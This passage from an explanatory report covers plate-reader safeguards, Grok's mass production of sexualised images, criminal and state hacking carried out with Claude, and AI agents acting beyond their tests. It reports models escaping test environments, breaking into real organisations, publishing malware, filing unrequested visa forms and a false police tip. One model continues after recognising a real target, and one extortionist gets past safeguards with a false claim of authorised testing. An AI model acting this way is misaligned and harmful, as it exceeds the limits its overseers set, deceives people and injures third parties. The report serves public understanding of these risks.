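|---|---|---|---|
| A person checks the plate and the listing | Catches most misreads and stale entries | No effect | No effect |
| Search logs and audits | Little effect | Deter misuse and help to prove it | Little effect if the search is lawful |
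| Short retention | Leaves fewer old sightings to misinterpret | Leaves less history to look up | Shortens the record of everyone's movements |
| Limits on sharing | Reduce chance matches from distant cameras | Shrink the area an officer can search | Let fewer agencies see the record |

Roseville's procedure deals with both misreads and stale lists. A dispatcher compares the photograph with the listed plate, then asks the agency that listed the car whether the car is still wanted. An officer must also see the physical plate and read the number back before making a stop. These checks would not have helped Isaacs, whose plate the camera had read correctly. A rule requiring officers to look for evidence against a match and report what they find would have helped her.

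Logs help only if someone reads them and officers enter meaningful reasons for their searches. In Norfolk, the three most common reasons, "cj", "stolen" and "inv", accounted for nearly a third of 230,000 searches over two years. One officer repeatedly typed "la la la la", and nobody noticed. Since July 2025, Flock has let agencies choose whether to require a case number, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In April 2026, the company added Audit Assistance, a tool that looks for suspicious patterns such as repeated searches for one plate or bursts of searches in the middle of the night. The sheriff of Bibb County, Georgia, credited the tool with exposing three deputies, whom his office arrested, but only about a third of agencies had switched it on by August, Techlicious reported.

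Flock then announced that it would make these tools compulsory. *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* (Langley, 2026) states that every agency must use Audit Assistance and require case codes, and that the software will lock out officers whose searches look abnormal. The deadline for these changes is 1 January 2027. Fortune (2026) reported that the standard retention period would also fall from 30 days to seven, with an exception for evidence tied to a case. The ACLU of Maine, a civil-liberties group, objects that there is no independent proof that the search-reason requirement works. Security Management notes that many of the changes depend on customers to enforce them. An officer can still invent a plausible code, which will go undetected unless someone compares it with the case file.

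A seven-day limit on stored records also has gaps, because someone who searches for a former partner several times a week can keep his own notes and never needs a sighting more than a few days old. Limits on sharing would have hindered Steffman more, since Bakely did much of her driving in a different town from the one he policed. Neither measure affects live alerts on a local camera, which need no stored history.

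The institute wants to go further and require a warrant for most searches of past locations. That would reduce routine tracking and make casual stalking much harder, provided the software blocked searches without a warrant. Christian Quinn, a former police commander who advises agencies and technology companies, warned in the Post that heavy restrictions on plate readers could discourage police from using them at all. The institute's Alasdair Whitney told senators that its proposed restrictions would not stop officers from finding a missing child or a stolen car. Its model law treats live data separately from historical records, so police could still be alerted when a stolen car passes a camera, but they would not have free access to a month of everyone else's journeys.

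## Sexualised images made with Grok

In the last days of 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of women and children so that they appeared in bikinis, in sexual poses or without their clothes. Grok made the pictures and posted them publicly. Almost anyone with an X account could do this. Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok and owns X, and his rocket company, SpaceX, now owns xAI.

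### Nine days and 4.4 million images

xAI had already added a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content in August 2025, TechSpot (2026) reported. In late December, Musk announced a feature that let X users edit pictures on the platform with one click. Users could also reply to a photograph, mention Grok's public account and describe the change they wanted. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation, counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account between that day and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days.

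X's first restriction, on 8 or 9 January (accounts differ), limited image-making to paying users. Those users could still use Grok to undress people in images, and Grok's website still produced graphic images for free, according to a timeline by Futurism (2026). The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) reported that people without a subscription could still edit images.

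On 14 January X went further and stopped Grok's account from showing real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. Conger and colleagues found that the account then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's app and website still let users make sexual images in private.

### How the product made it easy

The people pictured had no say in what Grok did with their photographs. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the research group AI Forensics, examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Nearly all were replies, and 97.5% of those replies came from someone other than the original poster. Many were only questions, but at least a quarter of all the posts were requests for an image. In several cases, teenagers had posted pictures of themselves with innocent requests such as "depict me as a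 ballerina". Other users then asked for sexualised versions in the comments, and Grok made them. Those users' requests would have failed if X had let people edit only their own photographs.

Grok also published each result on X at once, and the picture could appear beneath the woman's own photograph, where her friends would see it. Someone who uses an ordinary "nudification" app, which turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude, still has to find somewhere to post the result. This difference helps explain the scale of Grok's output. By comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for faked sexual images of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

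Grok refused too few requests. Common words in the requests Bouchaud collected included "put", "remove", "bikini" and "clothing", so many users apparently asked for what they wanted in plain language. X's restrictions of 14 January suggest it could have blocked many of these requests from the start, though the leotards suggest that a rule about particular garments would not have been enough.

### Counting the images

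The most widely quoted figures come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026). The Center, a British non-profit, drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok produced on X between 29 December and 8 January. An AI tool classified 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised, and the Center found 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children. Scaled up to all 4.6 million images, this implies about 3 million sexualised images, and about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

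A sample of this size leaves some uncertainty, especially for a rare kind of image. If *p* is the share found in a sample of *n* images, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For the images of children, *p* is 101/20,000, or about 0.5%, and the margin is about 0.1 percentage points, so the total could plausibly be between 19,000 and 28,000. For all sexualised images, the same formula gives 3 million plus or minus about 30,000.

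Classification errors could affect the larger figure, 3 million, more than sampling error does. The Center reports that its tool has an F1 score of 95%, a measure that combines precision and recall. If the tool had 91% precision and 99% recall, which would give that score, the true total would be 3 million × 0.91/0.99, or about 2.8 million. If it had 99% precision and 91% recall, the total would be about 3.3 million. For the images of children, people checked what the software had flagged and counted only those who were clearly under 18. This guards against counting adults by mistake, but the software may have missed some children.

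Two other studies used different definitions and dates.

| Study | Dates of the images | Images examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 | 53% showed people in minimal clothing |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | 525,000 | At least 41% were sexualised images of women |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 | 65% were sexualised images of women, men or children |

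Bouchaud's manual check found 30 images of girls or very young women in minimal clothing. That is 0.15% of the sample, less than a third of the share the Center found for children. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because much of Bouchaud's sample predates the surge and the Center's definition also covered sexual poses.

All three studies found that sexualised images made up a large part of Grok's output, but none shows how many people Grok depicted against their will. The Center did not see the prompts or the original photographs, so some of the images it counted may show the users themselves or people who do not exist. It also counted swimwear as sexualised, so its 23,000 images of children are not all illegal abuse material. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, goes beyond the evidence by calling them "at least" 23,000 images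 of child sexual abuse.

### An ordinary photograph, put to another use

A faked nude made with Grok is an abuse of privacy, because privacy includes some control over how other people use one's name and face. This is so even though making the image requires no secret information and, unlike a language model's correct guess about where someone lives, reveals nothing true about the person. A woman who posts a holiday photograph has agreed to let people look at it, but not to appear undressed in front of the same audience. On 5 January, one woman wrote "I didn't give you my permission" about a sexualised image of herself.

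Most of the people affected were probably not famous, since Bouchaud identified public figures in only 6% of the images. According to *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), the photographs of one plaintiff in a lawsuit by three teenagers in Tennessee came from a school yearbook and a homecoming event. Being careful about what she posted would hardly have helped her.

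Deleting the images does not fully undo the harm, because other people may have saved them. On 15 January, 29% of the images of children in the Center's sample were still on X, and some that X had removed still opened through a direct link, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

A photograph of an identifiable person is personal data under European data-protection law, so regulators can treat the sexualised images as a privacy matter. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* (2026) describes how regulators began asking whether X and xAI had a lawful basis for processing the photographs, as well as whether the results were offensive. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, X's lead privacy regulator in the EU, is investigating whether X built in adequate protection and assessed the risks beforehand. The UK's Information Commissioner has also opened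 an investigation.

### Are the users responsible, or the provider?

X held users responsible from the start. Early in January, it announced that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". In November it added that the people responsible had deliberately broken its terms of service and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". In July 2026 xAI sued a user whom police had arrested over abuse images, asking a court to make him cover the company's costs from his victims' lawsuits. In the complaint, which Masnick and Bode (2026) quote on the blog Techdirt, xAI reports suspending 52,222 accounts in 2026 and sending 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US clearing house, which led to at least 244 arrests.

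Users clearly bear some of the responsibility. Asking for a sexual picture of a classmate is deliberate misuse, because the user wants that picture even if he thinks of it as a joke. But xAI's enforcement record is weaker than it looks from its numbers. Harrison Dupré reports that, according to the clearing house, more than 90% of xAI's referrals lacked the information needed to act on them.

The claim about circumvention does not fit the large number of sexualised images on X, where one plain sentence was often enough to produce an image. It may be true of some explicit material. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Dark web users cite Grok as tool for making 'criminal imagery'* (2026) describes topless images of girls that forum users attributed to Grok, and making those may have taken some effort.

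Critics reply that the provider built a tool whose misuse was predictable and then kept it running. Even Masnick, who has long argued that users should be liable for what they do on a platform, objects to a company suing someone for using its tool in a way the company had enabled. The evidence from before the launch largely supports the critics. Nudification apps and forums had existed for years, and months earlier xAI had chosen to let Grok make sexual content. xAI's terms also prohibit "undressing or nudifying real persons". If that clause was in force before December, the company had anticipated this misuse.

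X seems to have done little to prepare for it. EU law requires X to assess the risks of its service every year, but Vergnolle found that none of its three reports assessed Grok. One of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites a Washington Post report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. This suggests that the company failed to look for the risk, but it is weaker evidence that somebody knew about the risk and went ahead. On the scale from the pharmacy example, the launch belongs at least under "foreseeable but missed".

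The company's position became much harder to defend in the first week of January. Fatimah (2026) reported in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* that by the 3rd, a message on Grok's account said that "we" were urgently fixing "lapses in safeguards". The chatbot may have generated the message itself, so it is poor evidence of what staff were doing, but by then the complaints were public. At the Center's average of 190 sexualised images a minute, or about 270,000 a day, Grok would have made 1.6 million more between 3 January and the end of the 8th. OpenAI, by comparison, changed ChatGPT's instructions the same day it concluded that its April update was flattering users.

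In June, WIRED found that xAI was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of prominent women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026), and xAI then removed the ones WIRED had found. It is less clear how far Grok continued to make new images, which is a different failure from leaving old ones online. Press accounts of an investigation by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection in September disagree. Hutchinson (2026), in *X continues to host CSAM content*, wrote that Grok was still generating banned content, whereas PCWPlus.hu's *Bármit is mond Elon Musk, az X-re átnevezett Twitteren még mindig vannak* reported that X had reined in Grok but could not control its users.

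From early January, then, "known and accepted" describes the provider better. It may also have sought a gain that depended on the harm. X's head of product announced on 6 January that the site had just had its highest engagement ever, but did not mention the images. Virginia's attorney general alleges that the company saw "a market opportunity for more profits" in allowing them, and Vergnolle cites a Le Monde report that French prosecutors suspect Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value. If either allegation is true, the provider also intended the images as a means to an end, like the fire in the example of Bob's garage.

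Nobody has proved this. Robins-Early (2026) reported in *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk’s AI chatbot used photos* that Musk has denied knowing of "any naked underage images" from Grok. The denial is narrow, since most of the disputed pictures showed people in some clothing, and many showed adults.

### Investigations and lawsuits

Ofcom, the UK's online-safety regulator, opened an investigation of X in January 2026. It can fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. In October, Ofcom (2026) published an update that covered both the Grok investigation and a review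 of how X handles reports of hate and terrorist content. Press coverage concentrated on the review. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported that X was responding faster but that Ofcom still had serious concerns.

The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. The central question is whether X properly assessed Grok's image features before offering them in Europe. The answer depends partly on whether Grok counts as part of X. Vergnolle argues that it is either part of the platform or a related system, and that platforms should not be allowed to leave a built-in product out of their reports. The Commission had not announced an outcome when she wrote on 3 December 2026.

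In the United States, victims sued first. Besides the Tennessee case, a proposed class action accuses xAI of knowingly allowing abuse images and using them to train Grok, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. Another plaintiff alleges that her stepfather used a photograph of her at age 11 to make more than 7,000 images, and that he chose Grok because it was less restrictive than other models. If she is right about his reason, Grok's weak safeguards attracted someone who already intended the harm.

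On 23 November, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX over Grok. *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes these as the first such lawsuits by states. *Two states sue SpaceX over sexually explicit Grok deepfakes* (Chen, 2026) explains that they rely on consumer-protection law rather than the Take It Down Act, a federal law against publishing intimate images without consent. The states argue that the company misled people about how safe its products were and deliberately gave Grok weaker safeguards to attract users. Because these claims concern the company's own conduct, blaming users would only partly answer them.

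### The EU ban on nudification tools

The EU AI Act's ban on AI nudification began to apply on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*, describes two prohibitions. The first bans selling, deploying or using an AI system that makes lifelike pictures, video or sound showing a recognisable person's intimate parts, or placing that person in a sexually explicit scene, without their explicit consent. The second covers child sexual abuse material. Companies that violate the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover.

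The ban appears to apply whether or not the provider wanted anyone to make such images. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) explains that providers may not put an AI system on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards against this material, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection. An app built to undress people plainly breaks this rule, but a general image generator can also break it if its safeguards are too weak, even if its terms of use prohibit nudification. The AI Act's broader concept of reasonably foreseeable misuse follows the same reasoning, since it covers predictable uses that a provider never intended.

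The wording may still leave out much of what happened on X. The Center's study counted a picture of a woman in an ordinary bikini as sexualised, but such a picture shows neither her intimate parts nor sexually explicit activity. The wording is more likely to cover pictures with transparent clothing or the most explicit poses. A woman shown in a bikini may have to rely instead on data-protection law, where the issue is whether anyone had the right to process her photograph.

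Enforcement has barely begun. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December that people in the EU could still reach nine of the ten most popular nudification websites. Vergnolle doubts that new prohibitions are the best approach when regulators have yet to enforce the existing ones vigorously.

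## Data theft and extortion carried out with Claude

In mid-2025 a criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programmers, to break into organisations, copy their records and demand money for keeping them secret. That August, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) disclosed the campaign, which may have affected at least 17 organisations in a single month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services, religious institutions and a defence contractor.

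The stolen data included social security numbers, bank details, patients' records and export-controlled documents. The criminal threatened to expose the data, rather than locking files until the victim paid as ordinary ransomware does, so backups would not have helped. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, occasionally more, with deadlines of 48 to 72 hours. Anthropic does not report whether anyone paid.

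Claude did much of the hands-on work inside the victims' networks. It also helped choose which data to take, read financial records to estimate how much each victim could pay, and wrote the ransom notes. Its plans for making money included selling the data and extorting the individuals named in it, so a patient who had never used Claude could have become a target. The ransom notes and plans that Anthropic published are simulated examples, not the originals.

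On the scale from the pharmacy example, the criminal plainly "aimed at" the harm. Grok's users often needed only one plain sentence to get a sexualised image, whereas this criminal gave Claude Code a cover story about authorised security testing. Anthropic did not want the thefts, but it knew that criminals would try to misuse its models. It justifies releasing the models by arguing that the same abilities help defenders. Like Flock, it has accepted some misuse in order to offer a product it considers valuable.

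### How Anthropic found the campaign and responded

Anthropic discovered the extortion through what it calls "ad hoc threat hunting", in which investigators search for suspicious activity. This suggests that its routine detection had missed the campaign. The company banned the accounts, shared technical indicators with partners, and began building a classifier (a program that flags a particular kind of activity) and another detection method. These steps may help prevent later attacks, but they could not make the stolen records private again.

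A ban also doesn't stop an attacker from continuing elsewhere. In October 2024, Anthropic's automated checks banned two of four accounts that a North Korean group had just created, before the group had sent any prompts. The group abandoned the other two. Its wider campaign, which tricks software developers with fake job offers, went on to compromise more than 140 victims, according to outside research that Anthropic cites.

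Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes criminals who stole API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use a model, and so did not need their own accounts. Activity on a stolen key appears to come from the legitimate customer, who also pays for it. One attacker worked for a month entirely on stolen keys.

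### Criminals, states and amateurs

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying operation that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the operation targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one illustrated sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next step. Over ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

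The 2026 report adds cases from every class of attacker. The table compares some of them with the two from 2025.

| Who used Claude | Targets | What Anthropic reports |
|---|---|---|
| Extortionist, 2025 | At least 17 organisations | Theft of medical, financial and other personal records |
| Chinese state-sponsored group, 2025 | About 30 organisations | A handful of successful break-ins |
| Russian spies, 2026 | More than 20 organisations, mainly linked to Ukraine and its allies | Theft of mailboxes, drone technology and, from a North African agency, over 300,000 national identity records |
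| Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group, 2026 | Companies and their customers | Theft of more than a terabyte from one technology provider, including millions of payment-card records |
| Chinese-speaking group with two undergraduates, 2026 | About 50 organisations | Theft of student data and citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses |
| Lone French-speaking activist, 2026 | 42 political and related organisations | Internal access to at least 14 of them |

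Anthropic concludes that intent now separates states from criminals better than sophistication does. Individuals seem to have gained the most relative to what they could do before. The French-speaking activist built a dark web search service where anyone could look up people connected to a political movement by name. It held tens of millions of rows of data, from earlier breaches as well as the activist's own. The activist also took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. Anthropic believes this work would once have required a team.

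The clearest case of a novice is a UK-based ransomware seller in the 2025 report, who apparently could not write the encryption without Claude but sold working packages for $400 to $1,200. Others were more experienced than typical amateurs. One of the Chinese undergraduates had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking.

States gained speed and persistence. The Russian group's agents automatically rebuilt its malware whenever security software detected it. But more automation did not always mean more harm, since a person directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a more modest change, in which attackers added AI to their existing ways of working rather than building new ones around it.

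### What Claude added

The number of victims does not show how much of the harm depended on Claude, because criminals stole and ransomed data long before language models existed. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) divides the assessment of malicious use into three stages: whether a system can do the harmful thing at all (plausibility), how well it does it (performance), and whether people use it that way in practice (observed use).

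The extortion campaign shows that a person working with Claude could carry out such an operation, but not that Claude could have done it alone. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat-intelligence team, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", as quoted in OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. In its November report, though, Anthropic wrote that humans had been "very much in the loop". Both statements can be true if Claude took part at every stage under a person's direction.

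Performance is harder to judge because it requires a comparison with the attacker's other options. Goldstein and Sastry cite a 2023 exercise in which students got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens. This alarmed policymakers, but nobody had checked whether a search engine would have helped the students as much. Later studies that made such comparisons had less clear results. For hacking, Goldstein and Sastry suggest comparing an AI system with specialised software, with one person using that software, and with larger teams of people and machines.

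Seventeen organisations in a month is a lot for one person, but Anthropic does not estimate how many the same person could have breached without Claude. The figure of 80% to 90% for the espionage campaign does not show how much difference Claude made either. It measures how much of the work Claude did, and conventional hacking tools also automate a great deal of work. Claude also sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a discovery, so the spies had to spend time checking its results.

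In 2026 Anthropic began describing the benefit to attackers as speed, scale and depth. One ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic argues that AI mainly lowers the cost of an attack and leaves the possible payoff about the same, so more victims become worth attacking. For example, a criminal with a 5% chance of getting $75,000 from a small charity would gain $3,750 on average. If the attack takes 100 hours of the criminal's time, valued at $50 an hour, it costs $5,000 and isn't worth attempting. If an AI agent costs $500 to run and cuts the work to 20 hours, the total cost falls to $1,500 and the attack becomes worthwhile.

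AI can help an attacker considerably even when its own attacks fail. In a July 2026 case, a Chinese hacker turned to models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, after other providers' safeguards had blocked similar requests. According to OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a public incident monitor, the autonomous attacks failed and the same person's manual attacks succeeded. But Forkast reported that the AI had found three vulnerable systems in minutes, a task that would otherwise have taken hundreds of hours.

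For observed use, Goldstein and Sastry ask what people use the system for, who they are and how often they do it. Anthropic's report describes the use well but identifies the extortionist only by a code number. Similar cases have followed, though how often they occur is much less certain. In November 2026, Israel National News' *Using AI agent* (2026) reported that Russian hackers had stolen hundreds of thousands of files from an Israeli company and used AI to set a $500,000 ransom and negotiate payment.

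### Doubts about Anthropic's reports

Many security researchers distrusted Anthropic's November 2025 espionage report because they could not check it. Such reports normally include "indicators of compromise", like internet addresses and digital fingerprints of malicious files, which other organisations can look for on their own networks, but Anthropic published none. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes one consultant who called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". The article contrasts Anthropic's report with one from the security firm Volexity a month earlier, which gave technical evidence and explained why the firm believed that a hacking group was using language models.

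Others suspected Anthropic's motives. Heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports that the researcher Daniel Card called the report a "marketing stunt". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of scaring people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. Anthropic does benefit when people think its models are powerful, but Meta also had an interest, because it had released open models of its own. The report also included details that would not help market Claude, such as its false findings and the small number of successful break-ins.

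A third objection was that the attacks were nothing new. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* quotes Kevin Beaumont as saying that the attackers "aren't inventing something new here". It also summarises researchers' view that agents could not yet carry out multi-step tasks without human input.

Anthropic's 2026 report answers some of this criticism. It includes indicators of compromise for several cases, and Microsoft had independently described one of the Russian group's methods in July. Anthropic largely agrees with Beaumont about novelty, writing that the attacks are familiar but their economics have changed. The doubt about multi-step tasks has not held up, since the report describes agents that worked against several victims for hours or days with little supervision.

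Evidence now also comes from companies that do not sell the models. In November 2026 the security firm Bitdefender described ransomware attacks on European schools carried out partly by a person and partly by an AI agent. Baciu, in *3AM Hits European Schools*, calls it the first such hybrid case the firm has investigated. This supports the claim that criminals use agents in real attacks, but it does not verify Anthropic's account of the 2025 campaigns.

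### What providers cannot see

A provider sees little beyond what people do with its own models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different points in an operation, so each company may hold only part of the evidence. Providers also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says the cases in its 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it found. Goldstein and Sastry warned in 2024 that no third party verified whether AI companies would catch particular kinds of misuse.

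Larger samples help only a little. In *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The share it rated as medium or high risk rose from 33% to 56% over the year. Attackers may have become more dangerous, but better detection of serious cases could produce the same rise. Careful attackers, including state hackers with private models, may never appear in such a sample. Goldstein and Sastry point out that if undetected cases differ from detected ones, collecting more detected cases can even worsen the bias.

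*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public dataset, combines reports from providers, security firms, governments and the press. By 17 November 2026, it listed 289 attacks since 2023 with reported or credibly suspected AI use. In 197, the AI only assisted a person, and in 25 it ran the attack on its own. Two or more independent publishers reported on only 57 of the attacks. The dataset includes only attacks that people noticed and reported, so its growth from 80 attacks in 2025 to 177 in the first ten and a half months of 2026 partly reflects greater attention.

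Open-weight models leave the largest gap because anyone can download and run them, and their developers cannot read the conversations or ban the user. Самусенко (2026) reported in *ИИ-вымогатели*, an article in the Russian newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*, that an extortion group called TITAN claims to run an AI tool on its own computers. The group says the tool sorts up to 700 gigabytes of stolen data in under an hour, finds the most damaging files and calculates the largest ransom the victim can pay. The group has reason to exaggerate, and nobody outside it appears to have confirmed these figures.

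Investigators can still learn about such tools in other ways. The same article describes leaked chats in which members of another group, The Gentlemen, discussed using their own AI to find valuable files. Victims' computers may also hold traces of AI-written code. But this evidence usually appears after the theft, when the provider of an open-weight model can no longer withdraw the model. The provider therefore has to apply any safeguards it controls, such as removing dangerous abilities, before release.

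## AI agents that cause damage nobody asked for

An Anthropic model assigned to fill in a practice form submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a real US State Department website, one in May 2026 and 19 in August. Nobody had asked for the applications or stood to gain from them. According to Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, Anthropic told the department about them on 8 October. A department official said that the department had processed none of them and that the model had not hacked its systems.

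Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published the next day, describes four kinds of behaviour: running commands on servers without permission, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, reaching restricted data, and getting around limits on a web tool. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations, partly at their request, so the fullest explanation of the visa episode comes from the press. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reported that either the practice page failed to load or the model closed it. The model, not one of Anthropic's most advanced, then went to the live site.

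An agent repeatedly reads a page, chooses an action such as a click, and receives the result until the task appears complete. When the practice page disappeared, the agent still had its instruction to complete the form, and the real visa application form was the closest match. Its browser could reach the public internet and submit what it had typed. A person doing the same exercise would probably have reported the broken page, knowing that a visa application is a formal statement to a government.

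Restricting the browser to the test pages would have prevented the applications, and an instruction to stop if the page was missing might have too. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic gave similar advice to the organisations that run its cybersecurity tests. It asked them to confirm that every challenge can be solved, because agents often look for another way to finish when a target is offline. It also recommended telling a model that it should not access the internet, rather than that it has no access.

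The May application was arguably "foreseeable but missed". The August ones are harder to excuse, because on 30 July Anthropic had reported that its models had broken into real organisations during tests. Those tests were hacking exercises, so a form-filling test may have seemed unrelated, but the company already knew that a test could reach the outside world.

Similar testing produced a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form about an unsolved murder and wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area". The police website had given no description, according to *Під час випробувань ШІ Claude Haiku самовільно подав 20 фейкових заявок* (Izvestia Ukraine, 2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. The testers had forbidden the model to create accounts or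 buy anything, but neither ban would prevent it from giving a false witness account. The tip had no contact details and was marked as spam. If detectives had believed it, they might have pursued an innocent person, as Florida troopers did after a camera recorded Lindsey Isaacs's car.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic reported in 2026

The visa applications were among the milder incidents that the two companies disclosed in 2026. These incidents happened during training, testing or internal use, not in products that customers were running.

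On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems.

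Each of Anthropic's tests was a "capture-the-flag" exercise, in which a model must break into a fictional network and retrieve hidden data (the flag). Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the company that built the tests had left a connection open. In the worst incident, a model took login details and reached a database that held several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by the time of its report had not noticed anything.

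The first review also missed a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reported it and described a wider search of about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of these for Claude to check more closely, and Claude found no further cases as severe as the first four.

| Incidents | Setting | Known extent and harm |
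|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models at Hugging Face, disclosed in July | Sealed cybersecurity test | Intrusion into live systems, which Hugging Face detected and contained |
| Four Claude incidents, disclosed in July and September | Cybersecurity tests with internet access left on by mistake | Stolen login details, access to company data and malicious software on 15 systems |
| Claude Mythos 5 at the UK AI Security Institute, disclosed in August | Cybersecurity test with internet access deliberately on | Unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs; the institute reports no resulting harm |
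| OpenAI agents on US government websites, disclosed in September | Agents that left their test environments | Unauthorised contact with several agencies' sites; one agent reportedly used login details it had found online |
| Claude web tasks, disclosed in October | Tests and internal use | A false police tip, 20 visa applications and access to restricted data; "minimal real-world impact", according to Anthropic |

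The three incidents in Anthropic's first review involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, the rate was 21%. The figures are not comparable, because the institute deliberately connected its test to the internet, while Anthropic's review covered many different tests in which internet access was only possible. Even at the lower rate, a million runs would include about 43 such cases.

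Both companies have since restricted their tests. Anthropic paused some of them, added software that can block suspicious actions before they happen, and in October cut off live internet access for all internal tests. That restriction will last until the company is confident it can control its agents, according to Сизов's *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes an eleven-day pause in training and testing its most capable models after one gained limited internet access. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without a live internet connection.

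In response to Anthropic's October disclosure, the White House told all AI companies to report such incidents immediately and repair the damage. Its task force called this "not optional", but Curi and colleagues noted that the statement did not specify the consequences for companies that failed to comply.

### Was it a mistake or recklessness?

Anthropic first said that its models had been misled. They had been told to attack a simulated network, so they treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. In July, the company described the three incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (the effort to make a model behave as its developers intend). One model's behaviour supports this explanation, because it stopped once it concluded in its written reasoning that the target was real.

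The other two models fit it less well. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company's systems, but continued each time. Claude Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing its malicious software on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then concluded that it was still in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026.

By the end of August, Anthropic had revised its view and identified two faults in the models as well as the faulty set-up. One was motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets new evidence to keep a convenient belief. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

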